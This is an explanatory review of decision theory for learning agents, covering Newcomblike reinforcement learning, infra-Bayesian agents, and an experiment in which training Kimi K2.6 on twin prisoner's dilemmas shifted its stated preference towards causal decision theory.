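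### Rewards that depend on the policy

The usual setting for RL is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, acts, a rule for what happens next, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Both rules look only at the states and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, define a Newcomblike decision process by giving both rules one more input, the agent's policy:

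Ordinary reward: R(state, act, next state)

Newcomblike reward: R(state, act, next state, policy)

Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The careful days will have fewer accidents. But if every such car is careful and everybody knows it, people will start cutting these cars off, which the day-by-day comparison can't reveal.

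In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes one box with probability *p* finds the opaque box full with probability *p*. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward for taking one box | Average reward for taking both | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

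Taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row, but always taking one box earns twice as much as always taking both.

A value-based learner stores one number for each act in each state, its estimate of the reward that will follow. After each act it moves that number towards the reward it received, and it usually picks the act with the highest number. This works in a Markov decision process because the true value of an act, assuming the best choices afterwards, doesn't depend on how often the learner takes it. In Newcomb's problem the true value of one-boxing is 10*p*, where *p* is the learner's probability of one-boxing, so the value changes as it learns. Because the learner stores only one number for one-boxing, it can't represent that one-boxing is worth more to a habitual one-boxer.

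Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. Under a ratifiable policy, every act that the agent ever takes has the highest value available to someone with that policy:

π(*a*) > 0 only if *q*(*a*, π) is the maximum over all acts

The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that the learner eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimates. The first assumption generally requires the learner to keep trying every act. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Philosophers already had the concept of ratifiability, which is close to the stable belief that Joyce looks for in Death in Damascus.

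So a learner with no causal graph and no concept of intervention can end up making the causal theorist's choice because of how it explores. When a habitual one-boxer occasionally tries both boxes, the predictor still predicts its usual choice, so the opaque box is nearly always full. These trials work like the experiment in which someone assigns acts at random and the predictor can't foresee them. If the learner stops exploring, the theorem's conclusion is weaker, and the learner may settle on one-boxing because it no longer observes the payoff from taking both boxes.

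The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Here it knows the probabilities but not which act the agent will draw. If it predicted the act with a fixed accuracy, the expected payoff of one-boxing would be the same under every policy. The problem would then be an ordinary Markov decision process, and the learner would take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can make pseudo-random choices even if someone can read the probabilities in its code. The two versions differ in the choice discussed earlier, between fresh and shared random numbers, and that choice reverses what the same algorithm learns.

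### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards vary smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0 and travelling does not change the reward. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

An "ε-greedy" learner takes its highest-valued act except in a small share of random trials, say 1%, so it can never give two acts equal probability. While it favours Damascus, Death is there 99% of the time, so staying earns 0.1 on average and going to Aleppo earns 9.9. The learner comes to prefer Aleppo, Death then shifts to Aleppo too, and the pattern repeats. The learner averages about 0.2 a round.

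A "softmax" learner favours better acts more gradually, so it can mix between acts. Bell and colleagues tried one on a version in which being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if it became decisive slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-act problem and proved that such a learner never settles in it. In another test, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose with the same probabilities as they did, and a loss took away ten times as much reward as a win added. These simulated learners kept cycling. Bell and colleagues suspect that the cycling would continue forever but haven't proved it.

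A learner that never settles on one policy can still do well. One example is an ε-greedy program in Newcomb's problem that averages all its past rewards for each choice and starts out one-boxing. Its estimate for one box is about 10. Roughly once in a hundred rounds it tries both boxes and gets 15, so two-boxing now has the higher estimate and the program switches to it. The predictor then predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the program gets 5. One or two rewards of 5 bring the average for both boxes below 10, and the program goes back to one-boxing. In 1,000 rounds it takes both boxes about 20 times and averages nearly 10 per round.

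The same program does much worse if it starts out two-boxing. It earns about 5 a round and usually finds nothing when it tries one box, so it never switches. Two-boxing is thus the only policy this learner can settle on, but it may not settle on it.

### Environments that can run the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and give the environment the agent itself as an input. In their open-source library, an environment receives the code for making fresh copies of the learner. It can train a copy on an invented history and base the real learner's reward on what the copy then does. Rewards in Bell and colleagues' setting can depend on what the agent would do in a different state, whereas rewards in an "extended environment" can depend on what it would do after any history, including one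 it would never produce.

In their example Tempting Button, a button is present on a quarter of turns. The agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates a copy of the agent with the button present, and the agent loses 1 if the copy pushes it and gains 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5.

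Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 turns, worse than the zero average expected from pushing at random half the time. Every push earned a reward, and nothing in the algorithms' experience connected the button with the losses on other turns. A search over whole policies would immediately choose never to push, because it evaluates pushing on one kind of turn together with its effects on the other kind.

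Alexander and colleagues also propose a remedy for some of these environments, called a reality check. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken the acts in its history. If not, it ignores everything else and repeats its first act. In real life the check always succeeds, so the agent behaves as before, and only its simulated copies ever get stuck repeating their first act.

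This raised the scores of two algorithms in an environment that rewards an agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. A copy of the agent with a falsified reward history soon finds an act that it wouldn't have taken, and repeats its first act from then on. The environment then rewards the real agent for that one act, which any learner can discover, so the improvement has little to do with self-knowledge in the usual sense.

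Simulation works here only if two copies with the same training act alike. Alexander and colleagues suggest having all copies read from one list of random numbers, so that the simulated copy gets the same draws as the real agent.

### Choosing by the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues have been developing a theory called infra-Bayesianism since 2020. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy whose worst case is best.

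In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent assigns no probabilities to the predictions. She imagines an adversary who picks the prediction that will hurt her most. If her act contradicts the prediction, the run is impossible and the theory counts it as no loss to her, so the adversary can't hurt her with a false prediction. If she takes both boxes, the worst the adversary can do is predict this correctly and leave the opaque box empty. The only prediction that could harm a one-boxer is that she will take both boxes, and her act would contradict it, so the agent takes one box.

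A theorem gives a condition under which this method finds the best policy for the original problem over many repetitions. The problem must be *pseudocausal*, which means that it has an optimal policy π* such that

if a policy π never leads to a situation where π* would act differently, then π is also optimal

A bad policy must sometimes do something the good one wouldn't. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging meet this condition, and the agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger.

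The transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition. The predictor leaves the second box empty for an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full, so she never faces that choice. The adversary can exploit this against an agent who would leave the thousand. It predicts that she would take both and leaves the second box empty, and nothing she does in front of an empty box can contradict the prediction. A small error rate makes the problem easier for this agent. If the predictor occasionally fills the box for a two-boxer by mistake, she will eventually see a full box and prove the prediction wrong by leaving the thousand. With enough repetitions, leaving the thousand becomes her best policy again.

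*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working program of this kind. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 10 and 1. With a predictor of accuracy α, shifting probability from two-boxing to one-boxing changes the agent's average payoff by 20α − 11 per unit of probability, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy is above 55%. The program was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and its beliefs about the problem never changed. It compared policies and chose the best, much like the program search, so its optimal score doesn't show that an agent could learn from experience that a predictor exists.

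### A language model graded against its own answers

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on games against itself. In each of the 32 prompts they wrote, the other player was another instance of the same model reading the same text. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 1. The defector gained 2 in half the prompts and 10 in the other half.

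Some prompts told a story, such as one about two market vendors who must each hold their price or cut it. Others hid the game inside a small task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. The researchers avoided words like "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The grader gave each answer the average payoff it would earn against the other 15, then compared it with the group's average:

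```
for i in range(16):
    others   = acts[:i] + acts[i+1:]
    grade[i] = mean([payoff[acts[i], b] for b in others])

for i in range(16):
    push[i] = grade[i] - mean(grade)
```

Training makes an answer more likely if its `push` is positive and less likely if it is negative. The run took 70 steps.

Suppose *k* of the 16 answers cooperate, and a lone defector gains 2. A defector earns 2 from each of the *k* cooperators and nothing from the other defectors. A cooperator earns 1 from each of the *k* − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 to each of the 16 − *k* defectors. Their grades are

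Defector: 2*k* / 15

Cooperator: ((*k* − 1) − (16 − *k*)) / 15 = (2*k* − 17) / 15

A defector's grade is higher than a cooperator's by 17/15, or about 1.13, whatever *k* is. If 12 answers cooperate, for example, cooperators get 0.47, defectors get 1.60 and the average is 0.75, so training favours the four defectors. Raising the temptation to 10 widens the gap. When all 16 answers agree, every `push` is zero and the group has no effect on training.

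The average grade in these groups is *k*/16, the share of answers that cooperated. As training produces more defectors, this average falls towards zero. A reader of the research note compared this to brain damage and blamed the algorithm. Others replied that standard RL works this way, because it improves each answer while treating the opponents' behaviour as fixed. Not subtracting the group's average would make training noisier but wouldn't fix this, because defectors would still outscore cooperators in every mixed group.

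The modelling choice is in the line that defines `others`. The prompt describes a copy, and the grader represents it by separate draws from the same model. It could instead pair each answer with itself, as if the copy shared the same random draw, or it could reward the two players' total. These are the grades when 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and a lone defector gains 2:

| What the grader does | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | What training favours |
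|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the other 15 answers, as in the experiment | 0.47 | 1.60 | defecting |
| Pairs each answer with itself | 1 | 0 | cooperating |
| Adds both players' payoffs, against the other 15 | 1.73 | 0.80 | cooperating |

Kimi's prompts would be the same in all three cases.

In the prompts with the larger temptation, the best shared policy is to cooperate only some of the time. If both copies cooperate with probability *p* and draw separately, each earns 9*p* − 8*p*² on average. This is highest at *p* = 9/16, where it is about 2.53, compared with 1 for always cooperating. The training pushes towards always defecting, which earns nothing.

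Defecting is not a sure sign of CDT either. An EDT agent who knows her own policy makes the same choice as a CDT agent, as in Newcomb's problem with independent draws. If she instead thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% is equally likely, her probability that the copy cooperates is two thirds if she cooperates and one third if she defects. With a temptation of 2, she expects 1/3 from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so she should still defect. She should cooperate only if she is fairly sure that her rate is near 0 or 100%. The researchers therefore had to look at more than Kimi's moves to find out whether it had become more causal.

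### How the training changed Kimi's opinions

Before training, Kimi argued at length in the two-vendor problem that its copy would make the same choice, and it held its price. After 70 steps of training, it still noticed that the vendors were identical but concluded that cutting the price was the only rational choice.

The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. The trained model named CDT 3.4 times as often as the original did. This is a bigger change than learning to defect, because the question mentions no game or reward.

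DTBench is a set of 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomblike problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The 407 capability questions have agreed answers, and many ask what a given theory recommends in some situation. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper independently checked the answers. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, and the attitude questions don't count towards the score.

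On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Just 3 of the 24 were about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 were about problems with predictors, 8 about problems with several parties, 3 about stag hunts (games in which cooperating is best only if others do too) and 3 about abstract problems. Kimi got nearly 90% of the capability questions right, so it could still work out what EDT recommends.

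This is good evidence that training on one kind of game can change a model's stated philosophy, but weaker evidence about how that happens. The training rewarded defection, and the text Kimi wrote before defecting was full of causal arguments, so it may have learned the arguments along with the act. Training a second copy of Kimi with one of the other two graders would help to show whether its opinions depend on which choices are rewarded. The researchers stress that they chose an extreme setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't expect companies to train models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma.

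They also suggest a defence, in which a model could choose the policy it would selfishly want every copy to follow and carry it out. With a temptation of 2, it would always cooperate, so the grader would have no defectors to reinforce. With a larger temptation, it would sometimes defect, and the grader would reward exactly those answers. The model would then need a reliable way to randomise, such as a tool that generates random numbers.

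### Better reasoners lean towards EDT

By August 2026 the best models could answer almost all the capability questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, and they believe a perfect reasoner would score at or very near 100%. The benchmark can still detect a weak model, but it is now of little use for ranking the strongest ones.

Models that do well on these questions also tend to side with EDT on the attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same pattern. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 for Anthropic's models alone, and only about 0.55 for OpenAI's.

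Models may move towards EDT because they understand decision theory better, but there are other possible explanations. Newer models' training data may include more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, and some companies train their models on the output of other models. A model may also infer that anyone who asks about such an obscure topic wants a one-boxer's answer. Part of the trend may arise because all models lean towards EDT and the more capable ones express that leaning more consistently. This can't explain all of it, because a model's overall capability helps predict its attitude even after controlling for how well it understands the particular scenario.

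"EDT" is also a rough label here, since few of the questions separate EDT from FDT or UDT. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each model named FDT 100 times out of 100. Their choice fits the answers that seven models from different companies gave early in 2026. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem, and all six that answered a question about the smoking lesion chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices.

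Some of those answers were less principled than they looked. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, two of the seven models switched to taking both boxes, which is what EDT and FDT recommend at that prize. Grok 4 calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010, then recommended one box anyway.

### Questions and simulations

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma and gave them a score, from 0 to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Without any mention of similarity, all the modern models defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine, including the untrained Kimi K2.6, never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and kept cooperating at higher scores. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of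 ten samples, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

The six models' moves are consistent with evidential reasoning. Their written reasoning partly supports this interpretation, because the argument that similar players will choose alike appeared more often as the similarity score rose. But some models cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed and wasn't available, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that measured only random noise. EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent has reason to think the choices are correlated, so the word "similarity" itself seems to have prompted some of the cooperation.

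A set of questions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior when a model plays a decision problem. Researchers can ask what CDT recommends and then whether the model agrees, which is how they could tell that Kimi's views had changed while its answers about the theory remained correct. They can also ask about situations that nobody could stage, and about why a model took one box, since EDT, FDT and a tendency to please the user would all lead to that choice.

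The weakness of testing models with questions is that small changes in wording can change the answer. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no every time, both before and after training. In a Newcomb problem, Claude Fable took both boxes under one standard prompt but only one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

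In a simulation, the model has to choose an act, and the experimenter can see what the act leads to. The similarity between players can also be a real property of the models. Instead of telling the model that two players are 80% similar, the experimenter can run two instances of it a few hundred times and count how often they make the same choice.
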